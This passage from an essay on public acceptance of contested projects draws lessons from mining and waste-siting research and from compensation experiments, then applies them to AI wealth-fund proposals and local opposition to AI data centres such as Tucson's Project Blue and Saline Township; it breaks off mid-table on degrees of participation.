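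People were more likely to accept a mine if the company listened to local opinions and respected them. This was true whatever benefits the project offered, so respect was not merely a sign that more money would follow. According to Okada's highlights, consultation that included a vote also increased acceptance somewhat, compared with consultation without a vote or no consultation. Mining companies sometimes avoid consulting people because they fear it will encourage demands for larger benefits, but Okada concluded that this fear is unfounded.

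But how much a company gained by treating people respectfully depended on the environmental risk its mine posed. This is a problem for any argument that treats safety and fairness as independent. Okada suggests that residents should take part in assessing the environmental risk, which would address both. For an AI developer, that might mean letting patients or drivers help decide which failures to test for, instead of showing them the results afterwards.

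Research in the United States confirms that people respond to harm when researchers vary it. Ajiga's *Public Preferences for Critical Mineral Mining in the U.S.* reports an experiment with 1,908 responses, in which support for a proposed mine fell significantly if it would deplete groundwater or reduce the number of fish. Jobs and state tax revenue increased support, unlike in the CSIRO letters. One likely reason is that people in a choice experiment compare different amounts, whereas each CSIRO participant read only one letter.

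These experiments support the claim that fair procedure can increase acceptance by itself, and that it still helps when benefits are greater. This claim is narrower than the one people often draw from the mining research. The experiments do not show that fair procedure matters more than safety, and the Peruvian results suggest that a developer has to attend to both.

### From questionnaires to real projects

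It helps to look at what happened to actual projects, because people who only imagine a mine don't live with its dust and can't find out whether the company's committee ever meets.

During a severe drought, the Australian city of Toowoomba held a referendum on adding recycled wastewater to the drinking supply. *Social trust, risk perceptions and public acceptance of recycled water* surveyed 380 residents a few weeks before the vote and built a path model linking trust, perceived risk and acceptance. Residents then rejected the scheme. Their vote doesn't contradict the model, which explains why some people are more accepting than others but doesn't show whether enough people accept a project for it to go ahead. Similarly, a hospital could identify every predictor of acceptance among its patients and still find that most of them didn't want an AI system.

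In *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?*, Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues (2021) collected 47 published case studies from 25 countries, in industries such as mining, energy and agriculture. For each case they recorded whether the firm had obtained or lost a social licence, along with ten conditions, including economic benefits, consultation, environmental change and protests. They then looked for *necessary* conditions, meaning that the outcome never occurred without them.

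None of the ten conditions, including consultation and a particular level of environmental harm, was necessary for a social licence. Both could still matter a great deal, because a condition can make an outcome much more likely without being required for it. But the result counts against explaining a project's failure by a single missing condition.

Dumbrell and colleagues found a combination of five conditions that reliably went with keeping a licence. Two fit the survey research: the project brought economic benefits to people outside the firm, and the firm consulted people adequately. The other three were little media coverage, few public protests, and an absence of well-defined and enforced private property rights.

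Those last three should worry anyone who treats a social licence as a form of consent. Little protest or news coverage is the kind of silence that Vanclay warns against mistaking for a licence. The finding on property rights is more surprising, because earlier research had led Dumbrell and colleagues to expect weak rights to make a licence harder to get. People without secure rights to their land may have less power to resist a project. If so, some of these firms kept their licence among people who could not refuse it.

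## Sharing benefits and burdens: when payment helps and when it backfires

Some surveys have found that people become less willing to host a project once they are offered money for it. This complicates the use of payment to make up for a project that burdens some people and benefits others. Standard economics predicts that a large enough payment will win over anyone who objects only to the burden.

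### The Swiss nuclear-waste survey

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository in their community. They then asked again, adding that the national parliament had decided to compensate all residents of the host community.

*The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), as summarized in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), reports that acceptance fell when residents were offered payment. It fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person a year, but larger offers did no better than smaller ones.

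A fall of 26 percentage points is very large, but the same people answered both questions within minutes, and being asked twice may have led some of them to think the survey was mainly about the money. Saying yes in a survey also had no consequences for them.

### Why an offer of money might put people off

Suppose the hospital offers patients who speak little English $100 to let its AI system rank them, and four patients refuse. One would have agreed for nothing, to help an overworked department, but now sees the request as a sale and thinks the price is too low. Another feels the hospital is trying to bribe her. A third wonders what the hospital knows about the system that makes it willing to pay $100 for his agreement. The fourth would accept $100 but is holding out for $200.

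Frey and Oberholzer-Gee favoured the first explanation, which economists call *motivation crowding-out*: payment displaces a sense of civic duty. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out a version of their model. A resident chooses a level of support, s, that makes the following as large as possible:

u(s) = p(s)[b − e + r] + m(s, r) − c(s)

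Here p(s) is the chance that the project goes ahead, which rises with support. If it does go ahead, the resident gains a benefit b, suffers a harm e and receives a payment r. The term m(s, r) is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and c(s) is what the resident gives up to support the project, such as the time it takes to vote.

The resident increases her support until a little more would cost her as much as it brought her. Whether a larger payment pushes that point up or down depends on the sign of

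pₛ + mₛᵣ

The first term, pₛ, is how much a little more support raises the project's chances. It is positive because more support makes the payment more likely. The second term, mₛᵣ, is how the payment changes the satisfaction that a little more support brings. It is negative if people feel less public-spirited when they are paid, and if it is then larger in magnitude than pₛ, the offer reduces support.

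The model shows that crowding-out could happen, but a fall in support doesn't prove that it did. Suppose instead that residents take the payment as a sign of danger, so that the harm they expect rises with r. The expression then becomes

pₛ(1 − eᵣ) + mₛᵣ

where eᵣ is the extra harm people expect for each extra euro of compensation. If that is more than a euro's worth, the first term turns negative, and support can fall even among people who never felt any civic duty.

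Cryder, London and colleagues (2010), in *Informative inducement*, raise the same possibility about medical research. Ethics committees worry that large payments will tempt volunteers to take risks, but volunteers may also take a large payment as a sign that the study is risky. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) explain crowding-out without assuming that people's motives or beliefs change. If people can earn a reward for something they would have done anyway, they have a reason to play "hard to get", either to make their help scarce or to hide how willing they are.

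These explanations call for different responses. Better evidence might reassure someone who sees the payment as a warning, and a higher offer might satisfy someone who is bargaining. Neither would help with someone who thinks the hospital is trying to bribe her, and a higher offer would probably make things worse.

### The German power-line experiment

Simora and colleagues tested payment on a much larger sample. Germany needs new high-voltage lines to carry wind power from the north to the rest of the country, but many people who support renewable energy oppose a line near their home. The researchers asked 6,568 household heads to imagine a referendum on an overhead line in their immediate vicinity, and told all of them that expanding the grid was crucial to the country's move to renewable energy.

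A computer assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group heard nothing about money. The second heard that their community would receive €100, €250 or €500 per household each year, which German law would require it to spend on nature conservation and landscape preservation. The third heard that each household would receive one of those sums directly.

| Offer | €100 | €250 | €500 | All amounts |
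|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | – | – | – | 66.8% in favour |
| Payment to the community | 64.7% | 64.6% | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| Payment to the household | 62.0%* | 61.4%* | 64.4% | 62.6%* |

*Significantly different from no payment at the 5% level.

Community payments had no significant effect, and household payments reduced support by about four percentage points. Different people heard different offers, so asking the same person twice can't explain the drop. The drop was also less than a sixth of the one in the larger Swiss survey.

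The effect is also fragile. When Simora and colleagues excluded city-dwellers, who are unlikely to get a new power line, none of the payments made a significant difference. A cautious reading is that household payments failed to increase support and may have reduced it slightly. That is still discouraging for anyone who hoped to buy acceptance, since €500 a year is a substantial offer.

The researchers then asked the 1,583 people who had been offered a payment and voted no to give one or more reasons. About 54% did not want the landscape spoiled, 37% said the offer pointed to negative consequences, and only 10% said it was too low, which suggests that not many people were holding out for more.

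The 37% suggests that some people read the money as a warning. But people gave this reason about as often when the money would go to the community, and community payments did not significantly reduce support. So the warning can't easily explain why household payments did worse. Crowding-out could explain it, because money that a council must spend on hedgerows is not a personal reward. This remains a guess, because the experiment did not measure anyone's sense of duty.

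### When incentives seem to help

Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from another randomised experiment. People became less accepting of nuclear power when they faced the prospect of a waste repository nearby. Bonev and colleagues attributed this partly to free-riding, where people want the electricity but leave others to live with the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free-riding, and the researchers concluded that such incentives could help solve the problem.

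One difference is that Bonev and colleagues evaluated a package that combined a payment with a local referendum. A payment may look less like a bribe if the community can reject the whole project. But this can't be the full explanation, because the Germans were also imagining a referendum.

People's reasons for supporting a project before anyone mentioned money may matter more. Half of the Swiss residents were willing to take the waste without payment, and two-thirds of the Germans would have voted for the power line. Many of them presumably thought it was their duty, or at least good for the country, so there was a good deal of public spirit for a payment to displace. Free-riders have no such motive to lose, and they object to the burden on themselves, which a payment addresses directly. No study has tested this explanation by making both groups the same offer and comparing their responses.

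Nationality may also matter. Simora and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Cohen and others, which found that community compensation slightly increased acceptance of power lines in most of the 27 EU countries it covered but reduced it in Germany. German reactions to compensation may therefore not predict how people in France or Poland will respond.

Payment doesn't always weaken people's motives for doing good. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* found no such harm in a follow-up to a Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. But each person in that trial decided only about their own vaccination. A power line also affects neighbours who voted against it, and they may resent those who took the money.

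This evidence is mildly encouraging for AI. Few people see it as their civic duty to let software rank them in a queue, so the hospital's payment would have less public spirit to displace than the Swiss offer did. Patients could still take the payment as a sign of danger or as a bribe.

### Cash, funds, jobs and shares

Money can reach people in several forms, and each leaves somebody out.

| Form | What it does well | Where it falls short |
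|---|---|---|
| Cash to each household | People can spend it on what they need | Looks most like a bribe, and the German households liked it least |
| A local fund | Everyone can use what it pays for | Whoever controls the fund chooses what it pays for |
| Jobs | Brings lasting income to some residents | Does little for those who can't do the work |
| A negotiated agreement | Can combine money with limits on the project | Depends on how strong each side's position is |
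| Part-ownership | Residents gain if the project does well | If they must buy their shares, the poorest can't take part |

Promises of jobs are common, but results from the letters CSIRO tested suggest that residents may believe the promises without becoming significantly more willing to have the mine.

In Canada, mining companies and Indigenous communities negotiate *impact and benefit agreements*. These contracts can include royalties or profit shares, hiring preferences, training, environmental monitoring and protection for burial sites. They became much more common after Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2004 and 2005 that governments must consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that could affect their rights. The duty falls on governments, but protests and lawsuits were delaying projects, which gave companies their own reason to negotiate.

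The terms a community gets depend partly on whether a project can go ahead without its agreement. Under the Nunavut Land Claims Agreement, a company must sign an agreement with Inuit before it starts a major project on Inuit-owned land, so Inuit can hold out for better terms. In most of Canada, no law requires an agreement, and a project may go ahead even if the community refuses to sign.

Circumstances also change after an agreement is signed. In 2013 Baffinland Iron Mines signed an agreement with the Qikiqtani Inuit Association for its Mary River iron mine on Baffin Island, and the two sides amended it in 2018 because the company planned to produce more ore than it originally had. The hospital might likewise start by using its system to rank patients and later use it to decide which of them to admit. People who had accepted a payment for the first use would have good reason to want new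 terms for the second.

These agreements are usually confidential. Some communities prefer this, for instance because they don't want to advertise that they allow mining on their land. But confidentiality keeps other communities from learning what a good deal looks like, while a company that has signed several agreements already knows. It also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company is keeping its promises.

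The best-known examples of part-ownership are wind farms. On the Scottish island of Gigha, the community owns three turbines and keeps the profits. In *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?*, Warren and McFadyen (2010) compared Gigha's residents with people in nearby Kintyre, where companies owned the wind farms. The islanders were consistently more positive about wind power, but people in Kintyre were not generally hostile to it.

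Ownership of the turbines can't be credited with the whole difference. Gigha's residents had bought their island in 2002, a few years before the turbines went up, and they chose the project themselves. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of receiving the profits from the effect of having made the decision. Three turbines are also easier to live with than a large wind farm.

To spread ownership of wind turbines, Denmark required companies building them from 2009 to offer at least 20% of the shares to local people, with priority for those living within 4.5 kilometres. Residents had to pay for the shares, so the offer was most useful to people with savings, and buyers could lose money if the turbines performed badly. Neighbours who couldn't afford to invest received no dividends but still had to live with the noise. In 2020 Denmark replaced the share offer with measures that included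 yearly payments to the nearest households.

### What separates compensation from a bribe

The same sum can be fair compensation or an attempt to buy people off, depending on how it is arranged. The experiments varied the amount of money and who received it, but none systematically varied the conditions below, so the case for them rests more on argument than on measured effects.

Timing is probably the easiest for a developer to get right. If the hospital brings up payment while its board is still deciding whether to buy the system, patients can treat it as one of the terms. If it waits until they protest, the offer looks like a reward for stopping, and patients elsewhere learn that protesting can bring payment. But patients can't judge whether an offer is enough until they know the risks, so it is better to explain the likely harms before discussing money.

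Who negotiates also matters. A patients' group that can hire its own lawyer and choose its own representatives may ask for something the hospital had not thought of, such as an interpreter at the desk. The hospital would probably have offered cash because it is simple. Somebody also has to make sure the negotiators don't benefit themselves at the expense of the people they represent.

Payment can't produce consent from people who have no way to refuse. If a hospital will rank every patient whether or not they agree, a $100 payment may compensate them, and the hospital may owe it to them, but it doesn't buy their permission. It is a mistake to treat accepting the money as agreement, particularly when the recipient is poor. Simora and colleagues found no evidence that lower-income households reacted differently to their offers, but the offers were hypothetical, so no household was deciding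 whether to turn down money it needed for a bill.

The purpose of a payment also matters. Compensation goes to the people who suffer a harm, in amounts related to the harm, whereas a payment for silence goes to whoever is making trouble. A good test is whether the money would keep coming if the recipient criticised the project in a newspaper. Even a generous contract fails this test if it forbids such criticism.

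Payment is also a poor response to some harms. The hospital in the invented example could avoid the extra deaths among patients who speak little English by letting nurses assess them, so it would struggle to justify offering those patients money to accept the risk instead. Compensation makes more sense for losses that a developer can't reasonably prevent and that money can mostly make up for, such as a drop in income.

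### Proposals to share the gains from AI

By 2026 American politicians and AI companies were discussing payment on a national scale. Most of their proposals involve a *public wealth fund*, an investment fund that a government owns on behalf of its citizens. The fund would hold shares in AI companies and pass some of the returns on to the public.

In June, senior US officials were exploring whether to take stakes in leading AI companies and share the proceeds with households, according to Chen (2026, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*). President Trump hoped to give Americans "a partnership in this revolution", according to Lichtenberg (2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*) noted that no legal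 mechanism existed for giving the public a stake in AI companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and spend money on housing and other public needs.

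OpenAI offered much less. It proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity and had been discussing the plan with White House officials for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

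The difference between 5% and 50% is easier to judge per person. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts Sanders's proposed fund at $7 trillion, which implies the companies are worth about $14 trillion. The table assumes a population of 340 million and a fund that pays out 4% of its value each year, entirely as dividends.

| Stake | Value of the fund | Value per person | Dividend per person each year |
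|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

These figures depend on share prices, which might fall sharply if the bill passed, and Sanders would spend part of the money on public services. Even so, they show that a 5% donation would be a modest payment. Only Sanders's far larger transfer would make a noticeable difference to most households' budgets.

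The proposals also rest on different ideas of what the companies owe. A donation is a favour, and the donor largely decides its size. Sanders regards the money as a debt, and his argument gives Hale (2026), *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*, its title. Alaska's residents receive dividends from a fund built on oil revenue, and they have a fairly clear claim because the oil lay under public land. An equivalent claim on AI companies would have to rest on something valuable that the public supplied, such as the writing that companies used to train their models. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. But someone who rejects the idea of a debt could still support a tax on the ground that very profitable companies can afford it.

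Trump has given a different reason, that Americans will like AI better if they benefit from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He may be right, but this makes the payment a means of winning acceptance, and the Swiss and German results suggest that people can react badly to that. Nobody has yet tested how a national dividend affects people's willingness to accept an AI system. A dividend would go to everyone and wouldn't be tied to a particular project, so it might look less like a bribe than a payment to a repository's neighbours does.

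Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, describes a poll in which most Americans said that AI companies should hand over half their stock. Those answers don't show what people would permit the companies to do in return. Someone who distrusts AI companies may want to tax them heavily and still keep their products out of the local hospital.

Public ownership could also make the government less willing to regulate. If voters receive dividends from AI profits, a rule that makes AI safer but less profitable would cost them money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes and argue that critics overlook their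 civic benefits. Much would depend on whether the shares carried votes and who cast them. Shares without votes would give people some of the money but no say in what the companies do, so they wouldn't resolve objections about power.

A national dividend also does little for the people who lose most. A taxi driver who loses their job to robotaxis would get the same $82 as a passenger who now pays less for a ride. Support aimed at displaced workers would help the driver more, but someone has to decide who qualifies. The United States faced this problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme that retrained workers who could show they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It would often be harder to prove that someone is out of work because of AI, especially a graduate who was never hired.

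A city that licenses robotaxis has an easier task, because it may already know who its taxi drivers are. It could charge companies a fee on each driverless ride and pay the money to drivers who lose work. In its busiest month in California, Waymo provided 1.53 million rides. At that rate, a $1 fee per ride would raise about $18 million a year, enough to pay 1,000 drivers about $18,000 each. That is less than most full-time drivers earn, and if many more than 1,000 lost their livelihoods, the city would have to raise the fee or reduce the payments.

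## Applying the lessons to AI data centres

A data centre is one or more large buildings full of the computers that train and run AI models. The people burdened by it are even easier to identify than taxi drivers, because they live beside it. Data centres resemble mines more than any other part of the AI industry does. They stay in one place, their neighbours live with the noise and the new power lines, and most of the gains go to companies and users far away.

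### How many people object

In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed building AI data centres in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published that May, compares this with the 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant when Gallup asked a similarly worded question.

Other pollsters have found less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports two surveys taken a few months apart. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI labs. Politico's *Poll* (2026) tracks opinion on data centres within three miles of people's homes.

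| Poll in 2026 | When | Where the data centre would be | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February and March | In your area | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March | In your local area | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown Partners | Published in June | Near your home | 34% | 38% |
| Annenberg | June and July | In your area | 61% | 14% |
| Politico | October | Within three miles of your home | 50% | – |

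Gallup and Annenberg polled at about the same time in March, so a change in opinion can't explain the 22-point gap between them. A likelier cause is that Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 30% did. In Gallup's poll, 71% were opposed and Fortune (2026) reports that 27% were in favour, which leaves almost nobody in the middle. Gallup also told people that the data centres were for AI.

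The rise in opposition to data centres is clearer than its current level. Annenberg found a 12-point increase in four months, while Politico put opposition at only 28% in January. *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

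Opposition is stronger still at public meetings. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* (2026) collects 10,202 comments from 906 local-government meetings in 2026. Of these, 90.5% were against data centres and 7% were in favour. Nobody spoke in favour at 73% of the meetings. Like the feedback forms in Britain's GM debate, the comments probably overstate how many people are opposed, so they are more useful as a record of what opponents complain about. Union workers were the only group mostly in favour (79%), probably because many would get work building the data centres.

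### Bills, water, noise and secrecy

Water was the most common complaint in those comments (36%), followed by quality of life (34%) and lack of transparency (33%). Most people raised several concerns. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources data centres use, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills.

Bills can rise because a utility that builds new lines and substations usually recovers the cost from its customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility spends $600 million to connect one data centre and spreads the cost over a million households for 20 years. Each household pays $30 a year, before interest, for equipment it didn't need. If the data centre's owner agrees to pay over the same 20 years instead but closes the site after five, somebody still has to cover three-quarters of the cost.

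In a Heatmap News poll, 53% of respondents blamed new data centres for rising electricity prices, up from 28% the previous August, according to Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026). Reason accepts that data centres need a lot of power but calls it "simply untrue" that any big data centre uses a dangerous amount of local drinking water. If that is right, better information should reduce some of the opposition. But a national argument about drinking water won't reassure people in a dry city unless they also see the figures for their own supply.

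Noise comes mainly from cooling fans and backup generators. It is a local harm that engineers can measure and often reduce. In a Pew survey in the summer of 2026, 49% of Americans said that data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby, up from 30% in January (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

Tax breaks raise a question about distribution, because residents may have to pay more or accept fewer services to attract a company that employs few of them. Residents often can't find out how much a tax break costs. The Answer San Diego's *Poll* reports that the campaign group Good Jobs First found that 14 states and scores of local governments don't properly disclose the revenue they lose to data centres.

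Residents also object to how officials make these deals. Developers often ask officials to sign secrecy agreements, partly to keep their plans from competitors and landowners. Neighbours may then hear about a project only when a vote is near. Somebody complained about a lack of transparency at 76% of the meetings in American Sentiment's collection, and about a rushed review at 68%. Many speakers alleged corruption. American Sentiment considers these accusations overwhelmingly false, but residents who can't see a contract have no easy way to check.

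### Project Blue in Tucson

Project Blue, a plan for data centres on 290 acres near Tucson, Arizona, shows how these complaints build on each other. Its first phase has a price of $3.6 billion. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, met the project's leaders in 2023 to promote the city. She later said she had not known that it was a data centre or that Amazon would run it, according to AZ Luminaria (2025). Council member Nikki Lee said that a city economic official had signed a secrecy agreement, which Lee understood to cover the whole city organisation.

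According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, the supervisors of Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, rezoned the land for the project on 17 June 2025. They also approved the sale of the land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. But Beale wanted city water, which required Tucson to annex the site. In July, city officials released some figures on the project's water and energy use. The data centres would have been the biggest customer of both the city's water utility and the local electricity company.

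Beale says it held information sessions and promised to replace the reclaimed water it used "drop-for-drop", for instance by repairing leaks and developing new sources (Beale Infrastructure, 2025). Murphy reports that Beale also expected to create 3,000 construction jobs and 180 long-term ones.

The promise to replace the water addressed one of the residents' questions, but they had also asked why officials had kept the project secret and whether anyone could still refuse it. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council to discuss Project Blue for first time Wednesday* (2025) reports that Lee wrote the day before the council met that the decision was "not whether Project Blue will exist" but whether Tucson would help to shape it. It also reports that another council member, Karin Uhlich, opposed going ahead until the city had a stronger law on data centres.

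More than a hundred opponents came to the meeting on 6 August. One of their signs read, "Are you my Representative or not???", according to the Arizona Daily Star. The council voted unanimously against annexing the land. A later Star article says the secrecy helped lead to that vote.

Beale then changed the design to a closed-loop air-cooling system that would not connect to the local water supply, which went further than its earlier promise on water. Residents had asked whether the project should go ahead, not how Beale could manage without Tucson's water, and their council had voted against helping it. The new design reduced the harm, but it also let Beale build under the county's rules without the city's agreement.

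The dispute then moved to other harms. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reports that critics still worried about energy demand and about air and water contamination, while Beale said that only emergency generators would produce emissions. Amazon withdrew after the switch to air cooling. The county's supervisors still approved a binding agreement with Beale by three votes to two, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*.

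Telling residents in 2023 might not have saved the original plan, since people with two years to study its demand for water and power might have opposed it just as firmly. But Beale would have learned of any opposition before designing a project around the city's water, and the council could have judged the data centre without also having to consider the secrecy.

### Pledges to pay for power

Companies have good reason to offer something. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute estimates in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. In February, Clark and Halsey argued in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter* (2026) that old power grids and slow connections were a far greater risk to the industry, but opposition has grown since.

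In March 2026 large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House not to pass higher utility costs on to consumers. The pledge is not binding (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows Most in US Know Corporate Greed Is to Blame*). In August Josh Riley, a member of Congress from New York, introduced a bill to make developers and operators pay for the power generation and grid upgrades that their data centres need (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026).

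A binding duty to pay for upgrades would remove the $30 charge in the invented example, provided the company had to keep paying after it left. Bills could still rise. If data centres buy power faster than anyone builds new plants, electricity becomes more expensive for everybody on the grid, including households that need no new lines. Reason therefore recommends producing more energy.

Pledges seem to affect opinion. In October, Chalfant (2026) reported in Semafor's *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoria by committing to pay for related electricity costs and to reduce local environmental damage. But someone who no longer wants a statewide ban may still oppose a data centre near home. People answering a poll may also assume that the company will keep its word, which many neighbours doubt.

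### A benefit agreement in Saline Township

In Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 residents, a developer offered benefits after the township board refused its data centre. The board rejected the $7 billion project, planned for Oracle and OpenAI, in September 2025. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, alleging that the township's zoning unlawfully excluded the project. In October the board voted 4–1 to settle.

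The settlement provides $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for community investment (Planet Detroit, 2025). The $14 million total is 0.2% of the project's cost, or about $6,100 per township resident, although the fire money also benefits people outside the township. The company must also repair neighbours' wells if its operations dry them up.

These are useful terms, and the promise about wells protects the people most exposed to that harm. But the board was choosing between settling and fighting a lawsuit that its lawyers thought would be hard to win. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, said the vote should not be taken as support for the project and was "not a choice between do we want it or not", according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). The settlement is legally a *consent judgment*,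 which means only that both sides in the lawsuit accepted it.

Josh Lebaron, who lives about 500 yards from the site, predicted that the company would break the water agreement. The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center* reports that he also questioned the character of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That December, Pitcock (2025) stressed in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* that Oracle was running 147 data centres and was "highly experienced" in building them. This is evidence of competence, but Lebaron doubted the companies' integrity, which seemed to matter more in the Portuguese mining survey.

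The conflict continued after the settlement. A neighbour, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to challenge the settlement in court, alleging that the board had not voted in public, but a judge refused to let her join the case (Planet Detroit). 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats* reports that the township's treasurer resigned in May 2026 over threats. Nothing in the dispute justifies the threats, but local officials were left to face residents' anger about a project the board had originally rejected.

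### Moratoria

Some governments have paused construction. By July 2026 Seattle had passed a one-year moratorium, which supporters said would give the city time to develop safeguards (Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026)). New York and Texas have also paused permits for large data centres, according to Annenberg.

A pause can correct an imbalance that Project Blue made obvious. A developer may spend years preparing a proposal that a council has weeks to consider, with no law written for such a project. During a moratorium, the council can hire experts and set rules on noise, water and disclosure before any particular company is waiting for an answer. But a pause that produces no rules only postpones the dispute. It also delays construction jobs and tax revenue, and the developer may take the project to a town with weaker protections.

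Support for moratoria depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. In Oregon, 66% of voters supported temporarily blocking construction of AI data centres (OPB, 2026). In a July poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2,202 registered voters had to choose between a moratorium and an alternative (ARI, 2026).

| Poll | What people could support | Share choosing or supporting it |
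|---|---|---|
| OPB, Oregon | A temporary block on construction | 66% |
| Milltown Partners | A moratorium on new construction | 49% |
| ARI | A halt to all new data centres, instead of clear rules | 23% |
| ARI | Clear rules that allow "responsible data centers", instead of a halt | 57% |

ARI's question listed advantages of clear rules, including community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher electric bills, but listed none for a halt. Even so, the result suggests that many supporters of a moratorium want it as a way to get better terms. A pollster who surveyed 800 likely voters in Texas similarly concludes that voters want "guardrails, not a ban" (Brown (2026), in *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo*).

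Better terms may win less support where a dispute has already begun. Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, found that most rural voters in counties with contentious projects would support a local data centre that ran on clean energy, but they were still less supportive than voters elsewhere.

### The site or AI itself

A developer can change the cooling system, pay for a substation and publish its contracts. None of this will satisfy someone who opposes the data centre because of what AI will do to jobs or to the power of large companies, so it matters how much of the opposition is about AI.

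Masley argues that people mostly mean what they say, and that the backlash is about data centres and the claims people believe about them. The Annenberg surveys support this view. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed a local data centre. Only 21% of the comments in American Sentiment's collection mentioned AI.

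But people at a zoning meeting have a reason not to mention AI, as did the nurse who wrote to the regulator about heart attacks. Local boards can usually act on noise, water and traffic, but not on the future of work.

Other evidence suggests that views of AI matter a great deal to opposition to data centres. In an August 2026 poll by Public First (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that supports building data centres, people who thought AI was bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centres. They were also more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap was far wider for data centres. The National Security Institute randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. It concluded that people judge the other three on their own merits, but judge the whole AI industry when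 they consider a data centre.

These findings are compatible. Doubts about AI could make people more willing to oppose a data centre, even if those doubts don't explain why opposition rose so quickly in 2026. Someone may have disliked AI for years but had no opinion about data centres until a neighbour's electricity bill went up. Local news may then have turned that dislike into opposition to a particular data centre.

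Rules on AI itself might therefore reduce local opposition. The AI Policy Institute, which favours such rules, asked 1,007 likely voters in June about a data centre in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out. Opposition fell to 38%, and a majority supported the data centre, when safety guardrails were included (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026).

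Mentioning the absence of rules probably made the first version sound worse, so the real effect may be smaller. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss safety in these disputes. But voters responded to rules that would bind the developer, which differ from a developer's own evidence that its AI is safe.

About a third of the opposition in that poll disappeared when the question included guardrails, but 38% of voters still wanted to keep the data centre out. Local terms can probably also win over many people who worry about bills, water or secrecy, if they believe the promises. But a township can't negotiate a national AI law or a share of the industry's profits for the whole country, so a developer who offers only local benefits will leave some residents' main objections unanswered.

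## Giving affected people a part in the decision

Residents of Tucson and Saline Township objected to the data centres and to how officials and developers had made decisions about them. Better terms don't address the second objection if the developer alone chooses them. Letting residents take part in the decision might address it, but organisations use "participation" to mean anything from sending residents a leaflet to giving them a veto.

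### What each degree of participation lets people change

| Degree | What the organisation does | What people can change | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tells people its plans | Only their own response | Patients get a leaflet about the AI system |
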